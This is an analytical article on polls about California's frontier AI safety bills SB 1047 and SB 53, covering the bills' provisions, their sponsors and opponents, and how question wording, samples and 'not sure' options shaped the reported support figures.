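# Polls on California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

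## The two bills, Newsom's decisions and how a bill is polled

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest and most capable AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later the Legislature passed SB 53, a narrower bill, which Newsom signed. Supporters and opponents commissioned polls, which found support for SB 1047 ranging from 28% to 78%.

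Governor Newsom was the most important audience for the polls, because a California bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. Newsom uses the veto often, and CalMatters (2024) reported that he vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills legislators sent him in 2024.

### SB 1047

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that trained an existing model further ("fine-tuning") would have taken on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. When the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed *SB 1047* (2024) in June,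 the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold number of operations, so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model for danger. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from criminal acts by a model operating with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

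From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General, who could sue them. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported dangers to the state. It also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

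Wiener agreed to substantial amendments on 15 August 2024, so a poll's date determines which version of the bill its question should have described. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state office, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or imminent risk. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. A question that mentioned the Frontier Model Division could be accurate in early August but wrong by the end of the month. A September question could still accurately mention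 a new state board.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval on 29 August. Newsom had a month to decide, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message to the Senate, he objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use (Newsom, 2024).

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener drew on those recommendations for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced most of SB 1047's mandates with disclosure requirements.

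The fullest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Employees who work on these risks receive whistleblower protection. The Attorney General can seek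 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no general requirement that developers test a model before release, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have. Large developers must disclose whether and how they assess catastrophic risk, but they choose the method. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. A survey question about mandatory safety testing therefore measures opinion of a policy closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, even if the pollster asked it in 2025.

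The dates and votes below come from the legislative histories in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Step | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Late amendments | 15 August (in print 19 August; more on 22 August) | 5 September |
| Assembly passage | 28 August, 48–16 | 12 September, 59–7 |
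| Final Senate vote | 29 August, 30–9 | 13 September, 29–8 |
| Bill reaches the governor | 9 September | 23 September |
| Newsom's decision | Veto, 29 September | Signature, 29 September |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener's law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

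### The organizations behind the polls

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organization that formally backs it, not the legislator who writes it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and against the power of large technology companies. Encode, then called Encode Justice, began as a youth movement for AI regulation. Economic Security California Action and Encode also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

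A bill's sponsors can use evidence of public support to help persuade a governor to sign it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were already claiming such support on the day the Assembly voted. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin said that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill".

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) polled repeatedly on SB 1047. It did not sponsor the bill, but it was not a neutral party. Daniel Colson founded it as a think tank to press for policies against catastrophic AI risk. In the mission statement attached to its September 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI wrote that the AI field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also planned to build relationships with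 lawmakers through polling and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Slingshot, the public relations firm that handled AIPI's launch, describes in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* how it regularly offered the polls to reporters as exclusives. AIPI's current website no longer mentions shaping public opinion and describes the institute as an independent research organization that tracks it. Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying nonprofit.

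AIPI aims both to measure public opinion and to change it, so it has a reason to prefer some questions to others. That doesn't make its percentages wrong, but readers need the full wording of the questions before they can use the figures. Pollsters call the document with this wording the toplines. It lists every question as respondents saw it, with the overall percentage for each answer.

On the other side stood the California Chamber of Commerce, which calls itself the state's largest broad-based business advocate to government. It opposed SB 1047 throughout, and CalChamber (2024) put the bill first in a published selection of those it would ask Newsom to veto. Its objections were that the standards were vague, that developers would answer for misuse they could not foresee, and that this liability would deter companies from releasing open-source models. (On SB 53 it was milder, and by September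 2025 its position was "oppose unless amended".)

The Chamber and the sponsors disagreed about what SB 1047 required. Wiener's office called it a "light touch" measure that put into law what the largest companies had already promised. The Chamber wrote after the August amendments that developers would have to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise". That was wrong about the final text, which required reasonable care and gave auditors, courts and companies several factors for judging it. But "light touch" is not a neutral description either, because the bill could keep a product off the market. Each side could write a one-paragraph summary in good faith, and voters would understand the bill differently depending on which one they read.

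### Polling a bill that few people know

That voter is the typical respondent. In a poll on a race for governor, most people have heard of at least one candidate and can infer a good deal from the party labels, so the pollster needs to supply only the names. The election some weeks later shows how close the poll came. But few people follow bills in the state legislature, so most respondents first learn of a bill from the poll question, and the pollster's summary supplies most of what they know about it when they answer. The public never votes on the bill, so there is no election result to expose a bad question.

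A poll's summary of a bill can be long: the main question in the joint poll that AIPI conducted with a critic of SB 1047 ran to nearly 150 words before the answer choices. It was a pro-and-con question, which gives arguments from both sides before asking for support or opposition. Other questions only describe the provisions, or give only one side's case. A question whose wording favors one answer is a loaded question, though people who disagree about a bill will often disagree about which questions are loaded. Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, which assigns different wordings to respondents at random, so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

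Pollsters choose whom to ask before they word the questions. One common method uses the voter file, the state's list of registered voters, which records details such as each person's age, party registration and which elections they voted in, but not how they voted. The pollster draws names at random and contacts those people by telephone, text message or email. The file makes it easy to identify likely voters, the people the pollster expects to vote in the next election. However, only a small fraction of the people contacted reply, and they may differ from those who do not.

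The alternative is an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take web surveys, usually for a small reward. Panels are cheap and quick. AIPI's joint poll reached 1,018 likely California voters in two days. But panel members choose to join, so people who never take web surveys have no chance of being selected.

Both methods need weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose half of a sample graduated from college but 40% of voters did. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person (40 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.2 (60 divided by 50). If 70% of the graduates and 50% of the others support a bill, the raw figure is 60% and the weighted figure is 58%. AIPI weighted its joint poll by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result. Weighting can correct only for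 traits the pollster measures. If people who worry about technology are more likely to finish a survey about AI, a correction for education will not remove the bias.

The margin of error is the range that sampling chance alone would produce around a percentage in 95 of 100 samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

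which is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,018 respondents the formula gives 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reported 3.5, probably because of the weighting: unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, in this case like a random sample of about 780. For a subgroup of 250, say the independents, the margin doubles to 6.2 points. The margin on a lead, the gap between support and opposition, can be nearly twice the margin on either figure. With an online panel all of these numbers are rougher than they look, because the formula assumes random selection.

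A poll's margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. Two polls of a thousand people each may easily differ by three or four points through chance, but chance does not explain why support for one bill ranges from 28% to 78%.

Part of such a gap can come from whether the poll offers a "not sure" option. Suppose 36 of 100 respondents favor a bill, 24 oppose it and 40 have no view. If the pollster offers "not sure", support is 36%. If the pollster leaves it out and the 40 divide in the same proportion as the rest, support is 60%, and the sponsor can announce that a majority backs the bill. The ratio of support to opposition is three to two in both cases, so it is often better than the headline percentage for comparing polls. But the question's wording can change the ratio too. People without a view who must pick a side have little else to base their answer on, so they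 will tend to support the bill if the question mentions only safety and oppose it if the question mentions only the cost to small business.

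## Polls on SB 1047 commissioned by groups that favored it

Groups that favored SB 1047 ran or commissioned six polls on it between May and September 2024, not counting AIPI's joint poll with a critic. All six found majority support. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI ran three polls of its own. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), a California charity, polled Latino voters with the firm BSP Research. The online pollster YouGov ran the national poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), for Economic Security Project Action, which called itself a co-sponsor of the bill.

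| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample and method | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters; voter file, phone and online | ±3.5 | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters; online panels | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters; online | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
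| AIPI | Late August | California voters | ±4.2 | 70% | – | – |
| BSP Research | Released in September | 902 Latino California voters; phone and online | ±3.3 | 75% | – | – |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide; online panel | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% | 10% |

A dash marks a figure missing from the summaries and news reports used here. The 10% unsure in early August is the remainder after subtracting support and opposition from 100%.

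### The same description in California and nationwide

Binder's poll described SB 1047 to respondents without naming it, as a "proposal" to make California companies test the next generation of the most powerful AI systems for safety risks before releasing them. If testing showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, for example by "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The state Attorney General could hold a company accountable for failing to test or to add the safeguards. The proposal was favored by 77% of respondents, including 55% of all respondents who favored it strongly. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents.

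The description mentions no costs or opposing arguments, and it omits the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, both still in the bill in May. To say no, a respondent had to object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. The 77% is therefore good evidence that Californians liked the bill's central principle, but weaker evidence that they liked the bill itself.

Binder's sample was better than its question. The firm drew it from the voter file instead of an online panel, and interviewed people in English or Spanish. (Its margin of 3.5 points is simply what the formula gives for 800 random interviews, with no allowance for weighting.)

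Support rose to 82% after Binder gave respondents information about the "core provisions". The memo does not reproduce that information or mention any opposing arguments at this stage, so the increase does not show how support would hold up in a public debate. Two other results concern attitudes more than the bill: 66% did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety, and 86% thought it important for California to develop safety rules. The memo opens by claiming that the "vast majority" called this a very high priority, but only 61% called it "very important".

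In September YouGov polled voters nationwide using almost the same description of the bill as Binder, after an introduction explaining that California's legislature had passed it and that it could have national effects. Support was 78%, with 54% strongly in favor. Binder had interviewed likely voters in one state four months earlier, using a different method, yet the two results differ by one point. Differences between the samples may have canceled out, but more likely the shared description largely determined the answers.

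That description was slightly inaccurate in both polls. It refers to "California companies", but the bill would have applied to any company doing business in the state, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Its mention of the Attorney General fit the September version better than the May one, because the August amendments had concentrated enforcement in that office, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

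### How the answers move within one survey

In July, AIPI asked a question that gave arguments for and against SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, published the full wording on AIPI's behalf in the toplines, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI described SB 1047 as a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then told respondents that supporters feared the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also told them that opponents thought supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would "needlessly create red tape and push companies outside of California", hurting small and open-source developers most.

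After the opening question, AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill, then asked about the bill as a whole again in several ways. The last column below excludes respondents who were not sure.

| AIPI's question, 9 July | For the bill | Against | Not sure | For, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill? | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents? | 57% | 16% | 27% | 78% |
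| Should Newsom sign or veto it? | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| Should your legislators vote for or against it? | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

Between the first row and the last, support falls by 12 points and loses its majority. Opposition also falls, so the balance between the two sides hardly changes, and more people are unsure. Some people seem ready to approve of a policy a pollster has just described to them, but not to tell an elected official what to do about it. An advocate could accurately quote 79% from this survey, and an opponent could accurately quote 47%.

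In one July question, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive (14%), just right (60%) or not aggressive enough (25%), with no "not sure" option. "Just right" is an easy choice for someone with no opinion. More than a third of the same respondents did not know how their legislators should vote on the bill, yet nearly all of them rated its strictness.

YouGov's question about Newsom also had no "not sure" option among its published answers, which were "sign it" (80%) and "reject it" (20%). Just before, the same respondents had supported the bill by 78% to 12%, with 10% unsure. If everyone with a view stayed consistent, 2 of those 10 percentage points went to signing and 8 to rejecting. Removing the "not sure" option therefore raised the headline figure from 78% to 80% but cut the ratio of support to opposition from 6.5 to 1 to 4 to 1.

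Respondents without a view account for most of the gap between YouGov's 80% for signing and AIPI's 52%. Among AIPI respondents with a view, 79% wanted Newsom to sign. The two polls sampled different populations and described the bill differently, so the near match is partly luck, but the 28-point gap between the headline figures does not mean that voters' opinions differed by that much.

AIPI's July questions about the elements of the bill show a similar dependence on wording:

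- 74% supported safety measures to prevent "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", and 5% opposed them.
- 73% supported an emergency shutdown capability, 70% liability for catastrophic harm and 67% testing for the capacity to cause it.
- 59% wanted cloud computing companies to track who builds AI models and assess the risks.
- 54% supported a public computing platform and 53% the Frontier Model Division, with about a third unsure about each.

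Respondents were more likely to support a stated safety aim than a new institution. Few opposed the institutions either (11% and 13%), so support was lower mostly because more people had no opinion about how the state should organize this work.

AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* misstates one of the July results, so its figures need checking against the toplines. It puts support for mandatory testing at 73%, and 70% among tech workers, but those are the figures for emergency shutdown. The correct figures for testing are 67% and 60%. Tech workers supported the bill by 64% to 17%, but the poll included few of them. The Future of Life Institute also published the results by subgroup, without the size of each. Tech workers shift the overall averages so little that they were probably about a tenth of the sample. Even 100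 random interviews would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Tech workers also don't necessarily build frontier models.

### Did support rise over the summer?

The evidence that support for SB 1047 rose over time is weaker than AIPI's headline figures suggest. Those figures were 59% in early July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August. After the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that support had risen over time across six statewide polls.

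AIPI's July margin of 5.2 points is much wider than the 3.1 points that 1,000 random interviews would give. Solving the margin formula for the sample size gives

*n* = 0.25 × (1.96/0.052)² ≈ 355.

AIPI's 1,000 interviews were about as precise as a random sample of 355, probably because of heavy weighting. The same calculation gives an effective sample of about 400 for the early August poll. YouGov's 1,136 interviews needed less weighting and were about as precise as a random sample of 1,000.

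The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For July and early August that is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, so chance alone could account for the 6-point rise in support. The 12-point fall in "not sure", from 22% to 10%, exceeds the combined margin for percentages that low, which is about 5 points. Among respondents who gave an opinion, support was about the same in both polls, at 75% in July and 72% in early August.

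AIPI has not explained the drop. Its figures for four individual provisions rose by 9 or 10 points each over the same four weeks: safety measures from 74% to 83%, cybersecurity requirements from 73% to 83%, shutdown from 73% to 82%, and liability from 70% to 80%. A change in who answered, or in how the survey presented "not sure", seems a more likely explanation than press coverage. Coverage may have informed some voters, but it would be odd for it to raise all four figures by nearly the same amount.

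The late-August figure is harder to dismiss as chance because it is 11 points above July's, and the combined margin of error of those two polls is just under 7. It is only 5 points above early August's, which is within chance. But the July and late-August figures are comparable only if the polls asked the same question. Both used the same sentence to describe the bill, but it is uncertain whether the late-August poll also gave the arguments for and against, as July's did. *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role*, Gardiner and Korte's Politico newsletter of 28 August 2024, mentions safety tests and liability for "catastrophic harm" but no arguments. If AIPI left the arguments out, that change could have produced the whole increase.

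Lovely wrote that all six statewide polls presented both sides, which is some evidence that AIPI kept the arguments for and against the bill in its polls. But he did not list the six, and they probably include Binder's poll, whose published question presents only one side. Support also did not rise steadily across the polls as a group. The first, Binder's in May, found 77% support, and AIPI's joint poll in mid-September found 62%.

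### Latino voters

The 75% figure for Latino voters comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which attributes it to question 34 of the BSP Research survey but does not quote the question. Without the wording, readers cannot tell whether respondents heard an opposing argument or could answer "not sure". The Latino Community Foundation's own announcement, *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024), describes several results on AI but does not mention SB 1047. The sponsors' statement after the veto, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, lists the foundation among the bill's supporters.

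AIPI's July poll offers a rough check on BSP's result. Its Latino respondents supported the bill by 60% to 20%, so 75% of those with a view supported it. This matches BSP's result exactly if BSP offered only "support" and "oppose". That format is a guess, but BSP did use a two-way choice elsewhere in the survey. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 56% called AI "just a new tool" and 44% called it a bad idea that would eliminate jobs.

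Another BSP result shows the risk of reading general approval as support for a bill. About 80% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favored regulating AI to make it "safe, secure and trustworthy". In July, AIPI had asked a more concrete question, about a state representative who supported SB 1047, and had included "no difference" as an answer. Of its Latino respondents, 38% said they were more likely to vote for that representative, 21% said they were more likely to vote against, and 41% chose "no difference".

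### AIPI's questions on Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Wiener for substantial changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. It objected to the Frontier Model Division and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic thought prescriptive guidance backed by such enforcement would be too inflexible while the technology was at an early stage.

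AIPI tested these and other changes on 4 and 5 August. The results below follow the wording in AIPI's release, *Poll*, which summarizes the questions instead of printing them in full. The last column is the remainder.

| Subject | Stricter position | Looser position | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill overall | Keep it as it is; AI needs a "safety first approach": 55% | Moderate it; it may chill innovation: 23% | 22% |
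| Enforcement | Enforce safety standards before any potential harm: 69% | Hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm: 17% | 14% |
| Whistleblowers | Protect contractors too, and any safety concern: 69% | Protect only direct employees who report violations of the safety policy: 17% | 14% |
| Frontier Model Division | Keep it: 56% | Remove it: 16% | 28% |
| Published safety protocols | No redactions: 51% | Allow redactions: 25% | 24% |

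These answers show Californians' broad instincts. When asked to choose, most preferred preventing a catastrophe to assigning blame for one afterwards, and they did not share the companies' worry about strict rules. The margins are far too large for sampling error to explain.

The polls are much less informative about the amendments. On enforcement, Anthropic predicted that fixed rules written early by a new agency would turn out to be wrong. The choice in the release between acting before and after harm omits that prediction, and a respondent could want prevention and still agree with Anthropic about how to achieve it. Questions about redaction have the same problem. "Should companies be able to hide parts of their safety plans?" and "Should companies have to publish details that could help an attacker?" both fairly describe one provision, but they would surely get different answers. Few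 respondents can have had a settled view on any of this. In July, when AIPI asked about the Frontier Model Division without setting out a choice between keeping and removing it, 34% were unsure.

Eight days after AIPI published the results, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the penalties available before harm occurred, and Anthropic moved to cautious support. AIPI's next poll found 70% support for the weaker bill, no lower than before, which suggests that voters' support did not depend much on those provisions. Support most likely held because few respondents knew that the bill had changed.

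## The Chamber of Commerce poll, the joint poll and the dispute over wording

A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found the lowest support for SB 1047, at 28%. The firm Bold Decision conducted the poll online among 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August 2024. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 46% opposed the bill and 26% were neutral. Strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%).

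Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, published five questions in full. Their order matters:

1. How much have you heard about AI? (87% had heard a lot or some.)
2. Is your view of AI positive or negative? (33% positive, 26% negative, 37% neutral.)
3. How important is it for California to lead the AI industry? (80% very or somewhat important.)
4. Do you support or oppose a proposal like SB 1047?
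5. Is the federal or the state level better for policies on safe AI? (51% federal, 25% state, 24% not sure.)

The problems with the August poll start at its third question. The earlier questions, on awareness and general attitudes, are plainly worded, and the answers look ordinary. In CalChamber's *The People’s Voice* (2025), a survey that Bold Decision helped to run three months later, 37% expected AI to affect their lives for the better and 29% for the worse. The August split was similar, so there is no sign that its sample was unusually hostile or favorable to AI.

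### The question on SB 1047, clause by clause

Before asking about California's lead in AI, Rosenblatt told respondents that unnamed experts expected AI to bring the state $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so the estimate implies growth of roughly 60%. Most respondents then agreed that leading the industry was important. In the next question they read that SB 1047 might drive the industry away, which made opposing the bill the answer consistent with their previous one.

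The poll's description of the bill began with "a new California state regulatory agency" that would determine how companies could develop AI models. This was the Frontier Model Division, which was still in the 3 July version of the bill on LegiScan. Wiener removed it three days after the interviews ended, so that part of the description was out of date by the time the Chamber promoted the results in late August.

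The claim that the Division would have determined how companies developed models is more doubtful. The bill itself set the developers' main duties. The Division could issue binding regulations on which models the law covered, but its safety standards were guidance that developers had to "consider". California Assembly staff described the Division's job as overseeing the process of testing and auditing. The Chamber's reading had some basis, though, because the guidance could spell out more specific requirements under each duty, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed rulemaking to prevent unreasonable risks among the Division's powers.

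In the next clause, which was the worst, respondents read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The amount is about right for a company the bill covered, since a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power risked a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat violation. But few people would call a company that spends $100 million training one model a small startup.

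A smaller company could have come under the July version, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, by fine-tuning someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price implied by the main thresholds ($100 million for 10^26 operations), that much computing would cost about $30 million, within reach of a well-funded startup but not a typical one. The Division had no power to issue the orders or to fine anyone. The Attorney General would have had to sue a developer for breaking the law, and a court would have set the penalty.

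Finally, respondents read that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could push companies out of California, along with investment and jobs. Opponents did argue this. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a technology trade group's page, includes a warning from the AI Alliance that the bill would "undermine California's economic growth". The obvious reply is that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving the headquarters would not have helped. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, put the argument to several researchers at leading AI companies, and one called it "complete nonsense". (Researchers do not usually decide where a company has its offices.)

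Respondents heard no reply and no argument for the bill. They also didn't learn its purpose, because the description never mentioned safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks. A respondent who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have had no reason to support it except a general liking for regulation. Binder's May poll for the Center for AI Safety was one-sided in favor of the bill, although it described the bill more accurately.

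Rosenblatt also wrote that likely voters "express great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs. His published questions cannot support this conclusion, because none of the five was about whether respondents were concerned. Respondents read the claim about innovation and jobs and then said whether they supported the bill.

### The criticism and the Chamber's reply

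Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber of Commerce poll's question was the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill found the question "really badly biased" and thought AIPI's was much fairer because it at least tried to present both sides, whatever one thought of its arguments.

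Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. This is a fair defense of the penalty figures and the mention of a new agency, but not of the references to small startups and bureaucrats' orders, which are the parts most likely to turn a voter against the bill.

Some of the criticism was also unfair. Lovely objected that the Attorney General could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The amended bill contained that limit when he wrote on 28 August, but the July version, which was current when Bold Decision conducted its poll, did not.

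Olle and the strategist both thought it significant that such a slanted question had not produced majority opposition. This point is weak, because a quarter of respondents chose "neutral" and 62% of those who took a side opposed the bill.

The Chamber's poll does not meet the strict definition of a "push poll", the term Wiener used for it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), the pollsters' professional body, uses the term for telemarketing that poses as research in order to persuade large numbers of voters. The callers often contact many thousands of people, ask only a few questions and hide who they are. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, far too few to sway an outcome in a state with millions of voters, and put its name to the results. The Chamber published the wording, although Lovely reported that it did so only after it had begun promoting the poll.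 The poll does have two of AAPOR's warning signs, a uniformly negative description and a non-random sample, but AIPI's online samples were not random either.

AAPOR distinguishes push polls from message testing, in which a campaign tries out its arguments on a sample of ordinary size. It considers message testing legitimate if the questions contain no false or misleading statements and respondents are treated fairly. Read as a message test, the Chamber's result suggests that opponents could win the argument among voters who heard only the opponents' case. Rosenblatt instead presented it as what voters thought of SB 1047. The clause about small startups was misleading, and "loaded question" is the accurate term for what the Chamber asked.

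### How much of the gap is wording?

AIPI had polled California voters on 4 and 5 August, less than a week before Bold Decision's poll, and found 65% support and 25% opposition. Support was 37 points higher than in the Chamber's poll, and the combined margin of error is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Undecided respondents do not explain it either, because among people who took a side, 72% supported the bill in AIPI's poll and 38% in the Chamber's.

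The two polls differed in more than wording, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to wording alone. AIPI sampled voters, while Bold Decision sampled likely voters. AIPI asked about SB 1047 at the start of its July survey, and Bold Decision first asked about it in its fourth question. Bold Decision offered five answers with "neutral" in the middle, whereas AIPI's July question offered "support", "oppose" and "not sure".

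Even if every neutral respondent in the Chamber's poll had supported the bill, support would have reached only 54%, 11 points below AIPI's figure. A more Republican sample could not account for the gap, since 57% of the Republicans in AIPI's August poll supported the bill. Polling only likely voters could not account for it either, because AIPI's September poll did the same and found 62% support. Unless the panels differed in some way that party and turnout do not capture, most of the gap came from the description of the bill and the question about jobs that preceded it, though how much came from each is unknown.

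The Chamber's result on federal policy should also be read with care. Rosenblatt wrote in a heading that Californians want the federal government, and "not California", to set AI policy. His question came straight after the description of SB 1047 and offered no option for both levels of government. It also left out what should happen if Congress did nothing. In AIPI's September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A voter could prefer a federal law and still want a state law in the meantime, so the two results are compatible. Nationally, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported strong opposition in both parties to a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

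### The joint poll

Critics had also objected to AIPI's own questions. Its July question put the opponents' case poorly and included the charge of "fear mongering", which someone with serious doubts about the bill might not want to endorse. In September, Daniel Colson of AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. They polled 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September, while Newsom was considering the bill.

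The results below come from AIPI's release. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the two sides from 100%.

| Question | For the bill or state action | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047? | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after further arguments? | 54% | 28% | 18% | 66% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, with prominent names on each side? | 48% | 33% | 19% | 59% |
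| Should California lead if Congress does not act, or only the federal government regulate? | 47% | 34% | 19% | 58% |

The opening question described safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It summarized the final bill reasonably well, although the phrase "regulate these AI models" overstates the board's job, which was to oversee an existing agency. Respondents then read that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify). They read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons last.

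This question is much better than the Chamber's, and no worse for the bill's critics than AIPI's earlier ones. But it left out jobs, costs and companies leaving the state, which the Chamber had relied on. Open-source competition was a serious objection among people who follow AI closely, but it is fairly abstract next to a biological weapon, and voters who have never heard of open-source software may ignore it. When Colson and Ball asked directly which danger worried people more, 54% chose malicious use of AI and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies.

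Ball's involvement hardly changed the headline result, which had been 65% to 25% in AIPI's early August poll. It may have had more effect on the question about arguments. In August, respondents had sided with supporters' arguments over opponents' by 70% to 16%. After Ball helped write the opponents' case, which now included the argument that long-term risks were a national matter, the result was 54% to 28%. Both figures changed by more than chance would easily produce. The bill had changed in the meantime and AIPI had switched to polling likely voters, so Ball's wording may not explain the whole shift, but the stronger case against the bill probably persuaded some people.

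Among people who took a side, support for the bill hardly changed from question to question in the July survey. In the September survey, it fell from 71% to 59%. AIPI's headline that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it uses only the opening question. On the question with prominent names, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1.

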